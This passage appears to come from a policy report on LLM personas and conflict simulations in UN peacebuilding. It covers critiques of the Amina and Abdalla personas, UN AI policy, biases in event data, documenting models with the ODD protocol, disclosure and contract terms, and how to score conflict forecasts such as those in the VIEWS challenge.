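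A single persona that always gives the majority's answer could score perfectly and still hide the minority from anyone planning aid. In one survey, 58 percent of people had borrowed money. The persona Amina said yes, which counts as correct, but a planner also needs to know about the other 42 percent. Building a hundred different personas might help if their answers varied as real people's do. Albrecht cites mixed evidence on whether they would. Argyle and colleagues found that carefully prompted language models could mirror the political attitudes of specific groups, while Boelaert and colleagues found that the models' answers varied too little and matched particular social groups poorly.

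Nobody tested Abdalla in this way. In a practice negotiation over aid convoys to the city of El Fasher, Abdalla first insisted on military escorts, then welcomed a monitoring system without military involvement, and finally proposed inspection teams of RSF personnel and neutral observers. Albrecht considers this mixture of resistance and conditional cooperation typical of armed groups, but did not compare it with transcripts of real negotiations. Abdalla also told the negotiator that the RSF was committed to protecting civilians and that the two sides should find a workable solution together. Chatbots tend to be agreeable, and a trainee who practises with such an obliging commander may be badly prepared for a real one.

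The conversation between the two personas raises the same doubt. They agreed on food, clean water, education and the welfare of women and children, although Amina reminded Abdalla that he needed to follow his words with action. Albrecht calls the agreement surprising and suggests that it points to common ground. But OpenAI's models wrote both sides, and each persona was asked in turn what it thought of the other's last remark. The agreement could easily come from the software, and the transcript alone is not enough to tell whether it did.

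### "Real refugees can be asked"

The university presented the personas at a workshop in New York in May 2025 to people from UN agencies, universities, technology companies and aid groups. Many were hostile. Madad (2025), an attendee who builds similar personas for clients, describes their objections in *Ask Amina*. Grainne O'Hara, a former director of international protection at the UN refugee agency, asked why anyone would build a synthetic refugee when real ones could speak for themselves. Daniel Naujoks of Columbia University said letting one voice stand in for millions was misrepresentation. Others asked who had the right to approve Amina's voice, and what would happen if refugees disagreed with it.

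One anonymous participant asked whether personas built from the aid sector's own reports meant that "we [are] just talking to ourselves". The test gives this worry some support. When the researchers asked whether most refugees in the camp were women and children, the persona Amina replied that "nearly 90 per cent" were, which is how an aid report, rather than a resident, would describe the camp.

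Madad also reports that several people objected to the word "agent", and argues that the personas had no goals, plans or memory and that nothing had gathered their material autonomously. This contradicts Albrecht's description of the Novapersonas software. The disagreement matters to a buyer because a system that doesn't update its own documents will soon give an outdated picture of the camp.

Some people still saw possible uses for the personas. Colonel Matt Dawson of the US Army thought they could help train young officers to negotiate, but asked how accurate they would need to be first. Others suggested that aid workers could use them to discover their own prejudices before meeting real refugees. The team said it had built the personas quickly and cheaply to provoke this discussion before a company deployed something similar without consulting anyone.

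Albrecht replies to the objection mainly by asking what would happen without the personas. Where war or disease makes a survey impossible, simulated answers may be better than no data. Where a survey is possible, personas could help aid workers write the questions or double-check odd results. Real surveys have serious faults too. Interpreters are often untrained, people may tell an aid worker whatever seems likely to bring help, and those who join a discussion group may not be those who most need aid. In a later blog post, *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, Albrecht (2025) says that personas should complement contact with refugees and never replace it.

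The working paper describes personas as an addition to surveys, but also proposes using them instead of older methods in high-risk situations. It suggests that the Amina persona's quick answers could help persuade donors to put certain groups first. Those answers would then influence a decision about who gets food.

Another problem with the reply is that "no data at all" is rarely the real alternative. An aid worker who can't reach a camp can still read the several dozen documents that went into Amina, or search them with a tool that shows the source of every statement. Such a tool would provide the same information without adding a face, a name and an invented family. Albrecht's first proposed safeguard, that users should be able to see which documents an answer is based on, would make Amina more like this tool. A persona can also reproduce the faults of surveys, since many of its documents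 are reports based on them. Where fighting makes new surveys impossible, the documents are likely to be old and thin. Albrecht notes that combatants in Darfur have deliberately destroyed telecommunications, which means that much of the online material has to come from nearby towns and the diaspora.

Refugees in eastern Chad can be consulted directly. Aid organisations had recently asked thousands of them about their lives, and the researchers could not have scored Amina without those answers. Albrecht recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur have the power to approve or change a persona like Amina, but describes no such approval of the pilot. If those organisations can be reached, an aid worker could put the question to them instead. A defender could reply that they might approve a persona once, in a quiet period, for use in an emergency when nobody can reach them. That is a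 fair point, though it depends on the persona still being accurate by then.

The case for needing Abdalla is much stronger than the case for needing Amina. Few RSF commanders will help a UN trainee practise, and colleagues who play the part may know little about how such men think. But there is no evidence of Abdalla's accuracy, and the published accuracy score is for Amina, a persona the UN could more easily do without. An office that wanted to continue this work should probably stop using Amina as a source of information about needs and ask people who have negotiated with the RSF to judge Abdalla.

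### The UN's principles and its model policy

The UN already has a rule about necessity. UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) translates a recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, into ten principles for UN organisations:

1. Do no harm.
2. Defined purpose, necessity and proportionality.
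3. Safety and security.
4. Fairness and non-discrimination.
5. Sustainability.
6. Privacy, data protection and data governance.
7. Human autonomy and oversight.
8. Transparency and explainability.
9. Responsibility and accountability.
10. Inclusion and participation.

The second principle matters most at the commissioning stage. An organisation should be able to justify its use of AI, and should use it no more than a legitimate aim within its mandate requires. Curiosity about what would happen is therefore a weak reason to simulate a real country. The tenth principle calls for consulting affected communities while the organisation is still defining the purpose, so showing refugees a finished persona comes too late. The seventh requires that people remain able to override a system and to decide not to use it at all.

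Principles this general don't tell an official what to do in a particular case. A UN task force tried to give more specific guidance in its October 2024 Framework for a Model Policy on the Responsible Use of AI, a template that organisations can adapt but don't have to use. The Framework sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, and the level determines who has to act before and during the use. It also provides for a review at least every 24 months.

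Two years is a long time between reviews of a conflict simulation. War broke out about two months after UNDP hired CulturePulse, and a company may replace the language model behind a persona several times before the next review. An office would do better to treat 24 months as the longest allowable gap and to review earlier whenever the language model changes, the conflict changes sharply, or someone new wants to use the results.

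### One model, two uses

Suppose a UN office owns a language-model simulation of ceasefire talks between a government and two armed groups. A training unit wants to use it for a two-day course for new political officers. A mediator wants to use it to decide whether to propose a prisoner exchange before or after a road reopens.

The course belongs near the bottom of the four levels. The trainer can change the names of the country and the groups, and the software needs no confidential information. If a simulated commander behaves absurdly, the trainer can say so, and the class may learn something from it. The worst likely outcome is that some officers pick up a mistaken idea, which experienced colleagues can later correct. The unit's manager could reasonably approve the course after a short written assessment.

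The mediator's use belongs near the top. The simulation would now represent real parties, and a useful run would probably require their confidential positions. If the model is wrong, prisoners may stay in detention and a town may go without food. The people affected have no say in its use and may never learn that a simulation played a part. The error would also be hard to detect, as with any what-if result.

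The mediator's use is less risky because the model only advises and an experienced person makes the decision. How much less risky depends on whether the mediator has independent grounds for rejecting the advice. A mediator with twenty years in the region may have them, but one who turned to the simulation because no other sources were left probably does not. This use should therefore require approval from a senior official outside the mediation team, who should have evidence about the specific comparison the mediator wants to make and be free to refuse.

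The exact labels will depend on each organisation's wording, but the mediator's use should rank higher on any scale that counts harm to people not taking part in the simulation. If the mediator later asks for the course's transcripts, the office has to classify that request as a new use.

### Rules that bind particular organisations

The Framework binds an organisation only if that organisation writes it into its own rules. In October 2026, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination still listed the 2024 Framework on its AI page, and no later policy for the whole UN system.

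The most important formal rules at the UN Secretariat, which includes the political and peacekeeping departments, are bulletins from the Secretary-General. In May 2026, the UN's public list of them, *Secretary-General's Bulletins (SGBs)*, included none with AI in the title. It did include a data protection policy from March 2024, which would apply to personal information in a simulation. The Secretariat also issues lower-ranking instructions and internal guidance, so it may have a binding rule on AI that isn't on the list.

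In the *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* (2025), the United Nations' chief information technology officer named Microsoft's Copilot Chat as the only free chatbot that staff may use for everyday work. Staff must not enter strictly confidential data, must check everything the software produces, and remain accountable for what they do with it. The guidance does not cover simulation or crisis prediction.

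The Secretariat's instructions would bar a desk officer from using a personal account on a public AI platform to simulate peace talks, however harmless the scenario. But the Secretariat also lets teams pay for Copilot Studio to build custom chatbots, and a mission could use it to make its own version of Abdalla. Under the guidance, this persona would be treated much like a chatbot that answers questions about travel claims, with the same security controls, even though its wrong answers could derail a negotiation rather than delay a refund.

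EU institutions have the clearest binding rules, because the EU's AI Act applies to them as well as to companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees their compliance. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes some systems for asylum, migration and border control, such as tools that assess individual asylum seekers, but does not name conflict simulation or the forecasting of crises between or within states. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An EU mediation team's simulation could therefore fall outside the high-risk category.

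NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, sets out six principles of responsible use, including reliability, traceability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The member states made these commitments about AI in defence generally, and none is specific to simulation. UNDP and the World Bank have their own rules, largely separate from the UN Secretariat's. Before signing a contract, an officer at either should get the current AI policy from the legal or technology department and ask in writing whether it covers a model that simulates a member state's population.

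## Recording and disclosing what goes into a model

Two teams can run the same software on the same conflict and get opposite results because they started from different inputs. Nobody can judge between the results without a record of those inputs. The inputs include data about the conflict, the rules written for the agents, the numbers adjusted to fit past events, and whatever a language model learned in training.

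### How news coverage distorts event data

Most conflict models start from event data, which are lists of battles, attacks and protests with dates, places and often death tolls. People compile ACLED (the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project) by hand, while software compiles GDELT from the news. Both rely heavily on journalists. ACLED warns that traditional media miss small skirmishes, violence targeting women, places too remote or dangerous for reporters, and long conflicts in which audiences have lost interest.

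*Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) counts attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories between 2000 and March 2023, excluding military operations. ACLED and two other international datasets contained 4,516 attacks. A Hebrew news site, an Israeli army list and the records of organisations sympathetic to each side added another 4,191, so the three datasets had missed nearly half of the attacks now known.

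The datasets missed half of the attacks, and they missed some kinds more than others. They contained 72 percent of the fatal attacks but only 50 percent of the non-fatal ones, and almost no rock-throwing attacks. They covered Israel better than the West Bank, although the West Bank had about four times as many attacks. They also covered attacks by Palestinians better than attacks by Israelis. The full gap may be larger, because the local sources have political interests of their own and the only news site in the search was Israeli.

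If a dataset missed the same share of events everywhere, its totals would be wrong but its comparisons would be right. Let c be the share of real events that it records in a district. Then

recorded events in A / recorded events in B = (c_A / c_B) × (real events in A / real events in B)

If a dataset records 80 percent of violent events in district A and 40 percent in district B, A will appear twice as violent as B even if the two are equally violent. A model fitted to this dataset will send its simulated peacekeepers to A.

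Researchers disagree about how often such gaps overturn a finding. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, recount a debate about mobile phones in Africa. Pierskalla and Hollenbach found more violence where there was phone coverage and concluded that phones help fighters organise. Weidmann objected that phones also help witnesses reach reporters. Pierskalla and Hollenbach then showed that their result held for the deadliest events, which reach the news anyway, and that it survived even if 25 percent of events in unconnected areas were missing. But the gap in Israel and the Palestinian territories was almost twice as large. In a broader test, Shaver, in *News Media Reporting Patterns and our Biased Understanding of Global Unrest*, reran published studies that had used official records, substituting news-based data, and could not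 reproduce most of the results.

Reporting delays add another error. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's data every week for eleven months and tracked when African events first appeared. For the week of 17 June 2024, the 30 June download contained 445 events, and the December version contained 870. A simulation started at the end of June would have left out about half of that week's events, as if they had not happened. Deadlier events tended to appear sooner, and events under heavy government censorship tended to appear later. The problem shrinks as reports come in, so it matters most for simulations that rely on very recent data.

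There is also no complete dataset to check the others against. Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*, criticises three researchers for using their own dataset, ACLED, as the baseline when comparing conflict datasets. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which produces a competing dataset, published the criticism, but the point is fair. A modeller can at least run the model on two datasets and record where the results differ.

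### Other inputs and their errors

- Surveys leave out people whom interviewers can't reach, and they go out of date. Some of the surveys used to test the Amina persona predate the war that Amina supposedly fled.
- Interviews depend on whom the interviewer asks. Razakason and colleagues describe a comparison of records from Guatemala, in which newspapers emphasised violence in cities, human rights groups emphasised events with many deaths, and eyewitnesses described a mostly rural conflict.
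- Officials' own views can be the earliest evidence of a new tension. A panel at the UN's Data for Peace Conference 2026 made this point, according to UNSSC, the UN's staff college. But five officials who have read the same cable are really one source.
- Written behaviour rules can contain the conclusion. If the rule is "an armed group that loses territory asks for talks", the simulation will show that military pressure leads to talks.
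- Fitted parameters copy the gaps in the data to which someone fitted them. Several sets of numbers may also fit equally well. Cautious households with many neighbours and nervous households with few can produce the same past refugee flow, then behave quite differently when a road closes.
- A language model's training data affects every reply, and no user can fully inspect it.

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) gives a reason to worry about the training data. For 22 countries from 2020 to early 2026, Nemkova divided the number of English-language articles in GDELT by the number of ACLED events. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, more than 200 times as many. Nemkova also gave two language models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, only a country's name and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level. Llama predicted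 such a rise in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, but it occurred in only 53. GPT-4o predicted no such rise in all 120 cases from the four most-covered countries and missed five escalations.

Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types instead of forecasting. For GPT-4o the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because "no" was correct 115 times out of 120 and the four countries included Poland and Belarus, where there was hardly any armed conflict. Both models are now old. The study measured news coverage, not the training data itself, so the link between the two is plausible but unproven. Still, anyone building a simulation can easily copy the method by asking the language model about the country before supplying any documents and keeping the answers, which show what the model will fall back on when the documents don't cover something.

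### Project Didi and Akord.ai

Two peace tools made outside the UN show how inputs can bias a product, though neither is a conflict simulation. Project Didi analyses news coverage, and Akord.ai is a chatbot.

Project Didi uses ripeness theory to search for promising moments. According to the theory, both sides have to become less confident of victory and see a way out at about the same time. The project's developers began with language from the years before Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement, then adapted the software to the war in Gaza. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that at the end of 2024 they still lacked the data to use a Palestinian model alongside the Hebrew-language one. The software therefore couldn't detect a condition that both sides must meet, because it could assess the mood of only one.

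The gap has since narrowed. *The 'ripeness theory' to promote peace in Israel and Palestine by Didi* (Guarguaglini, 2026), a January 2026 interview with the founder, lists the sources as 60 Hebrew-language Israeli outlets and 30 Arabic-language Palestinian ones. A group of peacebuilding organisations was then running a pilot. The number of outlets is a poor measure of coverage, though, because one may publish a hundred articles a day and another two a week. War also affects the two presses unequally. The Bureau cites figures from the Committee to Protect Journalists showing that the war in Gaza had killed more Palestinian journalists and media workers than any other modern conflict. A useful record would give the monthly number of articles and the software's error rate for each language.

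Conflict Dynamics International, a non-governmental organisation, built the chatbot Akord.ai from 1,500 documents about Sudan, with a focus on past peace agreements. It was intended to help young Sudanese people who lack access to expert advice. The organisation favours "political accommodation", a method based on power-sharing and compromise, and the chatbot's recommendations reflected that preference. Jonas Horner, who has worked on Sudanese negotiations, told the Bureau that armed groups had helped cause the present war by fighting to get into negotiations and be accommodated.

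The Bureau also found that a chatbot built on past agreements tends to recommend approaches that have failed, and gives shallow answers about why they failed. The documents probably explain much of this. A peace agreement lists what the parties promised, usually in hopeful language, while the reasons for its collapse appear in later documents. Negotiations that never produced an agreement leave no such text.

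Akord.ai's makers deserve credit for publishing their training data, which few companies do, so anyone can check which agreements it includes. But a list of documents doesn't show that the people who chose them had a theory of peace. The 1,500 documents are also far too few to teach a program to write, so Akord.ai is almost certainly built on a general language model with its own training data. The record should have separate entries for the documents, the theory of peace behind their selection, and the underlying model.

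### The ODD protocol

Agent-based models already have a standard format for such a record, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), which ecologists introduced in 2006. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues published its second update in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (2020). The protocol is meant to let someone rebuild a model from its description alone.

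An ODD description has seven elements in a fixed order. The first gives the model's purpose and the real-world patterns for judging the model, the second lists the things in the model and the variables that describe them, and the third sets out what happens in what order. The fourth covers up to 11 design concepts, such as what agents can sense and where the program uses random numbers. The last three explain in detail how a run starts, which outside data it uses along the way, and how every rule works. Most descriptions are five to ten pages long.

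Grimm (2020), in *ODD Guidance and Checklists*, asks for the origin, units and tested range of each number, along with known biases in the data. The protocol strongly recommends giving a reason for each choice but doesn't require it. For a model that might influence peace talks, the buyer should require those reasons. Here is a sample entry, set in an invented country, for one assumption, a household's decision to flee.

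| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place in the description | Element 7, rule "Household flight" |
| Rule | Each simulated week, every household still at home counts how many of its ten nearest neighbours have left. It leaves if the count reaches the threshold. |
| Number | Flight threshold, in households. Default 3, tested range 1 to 6. |
| Source and date | 140 interviews in two camps, February 2026. The median household left after three neighbours had. |
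| Known gaps | Every household interviewed had left. Nobody from the northern district reached either camp. |
| Reason | Interviewees mentioned neighbours leaving more often than nearby fighting. |
| Alternative considered | Leave when fighting comes within 5 km. |
| What the rule imposes | Flight spreads between neighbours. The size and timing of each wave come from the simulation. |
| Changes | 3 March 2026: default lowered from 5, the project manager's guess, to 3. |

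The line on gaps is the most useful. Families with a low threshold for fleeing leave first, so they are overrepresented in the camps. The typical threshold in the whole country is therefore probably higher than 3, and the simulated population will flee too readily. A reader who knows the country can quickly see this and say which number to change.

*VISA* (2026), a proposal for a more structured format than ODD, points out that many published descriptions are incomplete and that ordinary prose leaves room for interpretation. Grimm and colleagues admit that modellers often describe what they have in mind instead of the program, and offer a motto: "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". A buyer can check a description by asking someone outside the team to rebuild one important rule from it in a spreadsheet, without other help. If the results differ from the program's,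 either the description or the program is wrong.

### What to add for a language model

A language-model simulation has no written rule to copy into the seventh element. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) proposes an extension that records the exact model version, the date, the supplier, the full text of the prompts, how much history each agent receives, and how the program turns a reply into an action.

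Downes and colleagues tested whether details such as the wording of instructions matter by rebuilding a published experiment in which 24 simulated agents, meeting in pairs, choose one of two letters and score points if they match. The original instructions told the language model to answer as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. With that wording, 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When the researchers addressed the model as the player, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times as fast. Five other design choices, such as the order in which an agent's memories appeared, made no difference detectable with 20 runs. This was one experiment, rebuilt with a different language model from the original, so it shows that a single overlooked instruction can change a result but not how often that happens.

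Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified its main request to the language model. Of the 27 to which the question applied, 25 did not report how often the program failed to get a usable reply. One person did the scoring, so the figures are rough, but leaving out the failure rate could easily mislead a mediator. Suppose a simulated commander accepts an offer in 60 percent of readable replies, but a tenth of all replies are unreadable and the program counts those as refusals. The reported acceptance rate would fall to 54 percent, and a mediator could mistake the effect of a software fault for the commander's unwillingness to accept the offer.

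The record must include every change to the tool, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever approved it. The old version should stay available so that others can reproduce earlier results. Language models may also have helped to write the code or summarise the literature, and *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* suggests noting such help in an extra column of an existing standard for reporting data use. Propaganda can stay in the collection if it is labelled, since the UN conference panel noted that manipulated information may still reveal what an actor intends.

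### Who should see the record

A complete record of a peace-talks simulation could do a lot of damage if it leaked. It might contain the smallest number of prisoners a government would accept, which it told the mediator in confidence. An interview with "a teacher, aged 50" in a small village identifies the teacher. An armed group could plant stories if it knew which six news sites feed the model, and it would have a reason to build roadblocks if it knew that each one increased its bargaining power in the model. The supplier will also object to disclosure, saying that its code is a trade secret.

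The first two reasons are strong, but they justify keeping particular entries secret, not the whole record. Fear of manipulation justifies withholding exact sources and settings while the tool is in use, but it is a much weaker reason once the tool is retired. Trade secrecy is a reason not to publish code, but a poor reason to keep it from a reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Any of the four reasons can also be used to hide a bad test result.

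*From Black Box to Watchtower*, a May 2026 article by the rector of United Nations University, calls for data spaces with defined access rules, independent auditors, and transparency standards that don't force states to reveal sensitive capabilities. It doesn't specify who should see what. The following division of access might work for the ceasefire simulation with a government and two armed groups.

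The public should be able to learn that the tool exists, what it is for, who supplied it, what it cost and whether anyone is using it. UNDP's transparency portal listed none of this for the CulturePulse project. The public part can also name the datasets with their dates and gaps, the language model and its version, and the results of any tests, including poor ones. In rare cases, revealing that a simulation exists could wreck secret talks, and the office could then delay publication until a fixed date.

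Reviewers need the code, the complete ODD description, the prompts, the logs and the interview data with names removed. Disclosure to member states is harder because one of them is the government being simulated. If every member state received the full file, that government would have the model of itself and its opponents. Member states could instead receive the reviewers' findings and a list of what the office has withheld, with the reason for each item.

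The office should keep the identities of informants, the parties' confidential positions and any runs that use those positions in a sealed file rather than delete them. It should name a custodian and specify when the file may be opened, such as for an investigation into harm. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that software calculates from its contents. Any later alteration would produce a different code, so outsiders could verify, without seeing the file, that nobody had altered it.

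### Contract terms

An office can disclose only what its supplier has to hand over, so the contract should include terms such as these.

- The supplier delivers the code, settings, prompts and data in a form that lets someone else rerun the results. A third party holds a copy in case the company fails.
- The office, or a reviewer it appoints, may audit the work during the contract and for several years afterwards, and may share the findings.
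- The supplier gives written notice before it changes the language model, a data source or a rule, and keeps the old version running long enough for a comparison.
- The office owns the record and may publish the public part without asking permission.
- The supplier may not reuse the data for other customers or to train other models, and deletes its copies at the end.
- The supplier may not advertise the office as a user without written consent. This would have prevented some of the confusion about CulturePulse.

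A small company can promise all this for its own software but not for a language model that it rents. The large providers are unlikely to disclose their training data for a contract worth $113,000, and a buyer can usually expect at most a fixed version and a retirement date. The alternative is an open-weight model, which takes more work to run and whose training data is usually secret too. But the office can download it and keep it unchanged on its own servers, then repeat a result years later or audit the same model for robustness.

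### Personal data when the model contains everyone

The UN's Personal Data Protection and Privacy Principles, which a committee of senior UN managers adopted in 2018, cover information about any identified or identifiable person. They require organisations to have a legitimate basis and a stated purpose for using such data, and to use no more than that purpose needs. They also limit how long organisations can keep the data and whom they can share it with. The Secretariat's 2024 data protection policy adds binding rules for its own departments.

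A supplier can fairly argue that none of this applies to an agent drawn at random from census statistics, because that agent is not a record of anyone. But it does apply to inputs such as interview notes and many social media posts, which are personal data. Answering a survey about food doesn't mean a refugee has agreed to appear in a political model, so the survey's stated purpose matters. The diaspora forum posts in the Amina persona's document collection raise the same problem.

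The argument also weakens as agents become more detailed. The planned model of Israelis and Palestinians was to have 15 million agents with more than 80 attributes each. If a village has one pharmacist, the agent labelled as its pharmacist stands for a real person, and the program will assign that agent a religion, a level of anger and perhaps a probability of joining a riot. These values may be pure guesswork, but a security officer might believe them. A sensible rule is to leave out any attribute that the question doesn't require and any combination of attributes shared by fewer than, say, ten real people. This rule can't protect political leaders, because a simulation of a particular commander is still about that commander even if the builder disguises the name.

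A model can harm a group even if it contains no data on identifiable individuals. It can label a district as likely to revolt, for example, and the residents will bear the consequences if an army believes the label. The 2018 principles suggest that organisations also use them as a benchmark for non-personal data in sensitive settings where groups could come to harm. An office cannot ask 15 million people for consent, but it can publish a notice in their languages that lists the data and the purpose, and give an address for objections. It can also ask organisations from the districts concerned to check how the model describes their own communities before anyone runs it.

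## Scoring conflict forecasts against events

Even a complete record of a model's inputs doesn't show whether its predictions come true. To test that, in principle, the forecaster only has to fix a prediction in advance, score it against what happened, and compare the score with a baseline's.

Before a prediction can be scored, the forecaster has to write down the event, the place, the period and the source that will be used to check it. "Tension will rise in the north" is too vague to score, but a forecaster could write "fighting will kill at least one person in district 14 in March, according to the data ACLED has published by 30 June". The 30 June cutoff is needed because ACLED's count for a recent week can double as late reports come in. Someone other than the forecaster should keep a dated copy of the prediction.

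Developers often test a model on the past by hiding the last few years of data and having it "predict" them. This produces many scores quickly, but the developers know how those years turned out and can keep adjusting the model until it does well. The problem is worse with a language model, because its training text may describe the events it is supposed to predict.

### One hundred districts

Suppose violence breaks out in 5 of a country's 100 districts next month. A model that predicts no violence anywhere would have an accuracy (the share of all its predictions that are correct) of 95 percent, but it would be useless because it would miss all five outbreaks.

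A second model gives ten districts a 60 percent chance of violence, and four of them turn violent. It gives the other ninety a 1 percent chance, and one turns violent. If the office treats any probability above 50 percent as a warning, it gets ten warnings, six of them false alarms, and misses one violent district. The model classifies 93 of the 100 districts correctly, so it is less accurate than the useless model.

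Precision and recall show the difference. Precision is the share of warnings that come true, here 4 out of 10, or 40 percent. Recall is the share of violent districts that received a warning, here 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. The model that never warns has zero recall and undefined precision.

All three measures ignore whether the model gave a district 51 percent or 99 percent. The Brier score takes this into account:

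BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the model gave district i, and oᵢ is 1 if violence occurred there and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. For the second model, the four hits add 4 × 0.4² = 0.64, the six false alarms add 6 × 0.6² = 2.16, the missed district adds 0.99² = 0.98, and the 89 quiet districts together add about 0.01. The total is 3.79, and dividing by the 100 districts gives a score of about 0.038. A baseline that gives every district 5 percent scores 0.0475, so the second model's score is about a fifth lower.

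The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance of violence is q but reports p, the score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. She can't gain by exaggerating or by playing safe.

However, the second model is badly calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of the events this model gave that chance happened. Suppose the developers notice this over many months and lower those forecasts to 40 percent.

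| Forecast | Accuracy at a 50% cut-off | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns (0% everywhere) | 95% | undefined | 0% | 0.0500 |
| 5% everywhere | 95% | undefined | 0% | 0.0475 |
| 60% for ten districts, 1% for the rest | 93% | 40% | 80% | 0.0379 |
| 40% for ten districts, 1% for the rest | 95% | undefined | 0% | 0.0339 |

The corrected model has the best Brier score of the four, but a 50 percent cut-off makes it indistinguishable from the model that never warns. If sending monitors to a district costs C and would avert a loss of L, sending them is worthwhile whenever the forecast probability p is greater than C/L. When monitors are cheap and the possible loss is a massacre, a 5 percent chance may be enough to justify sending them.

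A claim of "95 percent accurate", like CulturePulse's, doesn't on its own show how rare the event was, whether the developers committed to their predictions beforehand, which cut-off they used, or how the errors divide between false alarms and misses. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

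### The VIEWS prediction challenge

VIEWS, the early-warning system run from Uppsala and Oslo, has organised the most thorough public test of conflict forecasts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) set out the rules and described the entries as the test year was beginning. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries predicting how many people would die each month from July 2024 to June 2025 in fighting that involved at least one government. Entries were due by 23 June 2024 and could use data only up to April.

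Teams could make forecasts for every country, for 13,110 grid squares covering Africa and the Middle East, or for both. Each square is about 55 km across near the equator. Most of the correct answers would be zero, since in past data 87 percent of country-months and about 99 percent of square-months had no deaths.

The organisers asked for a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, because a single number can hide a small chance of a disaster. A 1 percent chance of 120 deaths averages out at 1.2, which would worry nobody. To score such a forecast, Hegre and colleagues mainly used the continuous ranked probability score:

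CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the actual number of deaths, and the second term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of the Brier scores for every possible death toll. A lower score is better, and if the forecast is a single number, the score is the absolute difference between that number and the actual death toll.

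Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of 100 deaths next month and a 90 percent chance of none. A forecaster who reports those probabilities scores 1 if nothing happens and 81 if the deaths occur, an average of 9, where lower is better. One who always predicts zero scores 0 or 100, an average of 10. The accurate forecast is only slightly better on average, and differences between conflict models tend to be small for the same reason.

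The baselines were very simple. One predicted zero deaths everywhere, and another repeated the last known figure. A third, called Conflictology, treated a country's monthly death tolls from the past 12 months as the possible outcomes for any future month. The organisers added Conflictology after the contest had begun, so they did not use it to rank the teams, although one team had already entered much the same method.

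Such rules are hard to beat. In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict the change in deaths, most of the models did worse than a forecast of no change. In February 2025, more than halfway through the new test year, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that Conflictology was leading both the country and the grid rankings.

Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), a team from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, have since reported in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* that their models ranked first among all contributions at grid level in the live test. They don't mention whether the models also outperformed Conflictology.

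When the team compared its models with the baselines on past data, its main model had the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) in every year from 2018 to 2023. The margins were small. In 2023 the model scored 0.215 and the zero-deaths forecast scored 0.224. When the team reduced each forecast to its single most likely number, predicting zero everywhere had a smaller average error than any of its models in three of the six years.

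To find out whether such margins matter, Mittermaier and colleagues generated synthetic data with a similar share of zeros and gradually degraded perfect forecasts. Misplacing a tenth of the violent square-months worsened the score by 0.018 to 0.027. Their average lead of 0.007 over the best baseline is therefore equivalent to correctly placing roughly three or four more of every hundred violent square-months, and more if the predicted death tolls are noisy. The gain is modest but probably real, because it recurred every year.

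A mediocre model can look very good when compared with a weak baseline. For 2023, the rule that repeated the last known figure scored 9.75, more than forty times worse than predicting zero. This is probably because its data ended in October 2022, during heavy fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and a truce followed in November. A vendor who reported only the comparison with that rule could claim an enormous improvement, so a buyer should ask for several baselines.

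A few big wars also dominate any score based on death counts. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests another model against VIEWS, reports 57,166 deaths in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025, and at least one death in each of 77 countries. Underestimating deaths in Ukraine by 10 percent adds about as much error as missing a new war that kills 5,700 people. A mission concerned about new wars needs a separate score for them.

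### The Global Conflict Risk Index

The European Commission's main forecast covers a longer period. *The Global Conflict Risk Index and EU conflict Early Warning*, from the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, describes an index of the risk of violent conflict in 140 countries over the next four years. The centre estimates the probability of conflict and its likely intensity in battle deaths, then multiplies the two. The EU's early-warning system starts from the result, and people who know the countries add their own information.

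Multiplying probability by predicted deaths makes forecasts easy to rank but loses information. A 50 percent chance of 200 deaths and a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 100, although an office would prepare for them differently. A tester would need the probability and the death toll separately, since the Brier score applies only to the probability.

The main published evaluation of the index was part of a revision. The Joint Research Centre's *The Global Conflict Risk Index 2022* reports a systematic comparison of 14 models of probability and intensity, which the developers used to choose a new method. They also replaced several data sources to reduce missing values. Comparing models this way is sensible, but the best of the 14 can still be worse than a simple rule, and doing well on old data is easier than predicting the future. Forecasts made in 2022 looked ahead to about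 the end of 2026, so a full live test of the revised index is only now becoming possible.

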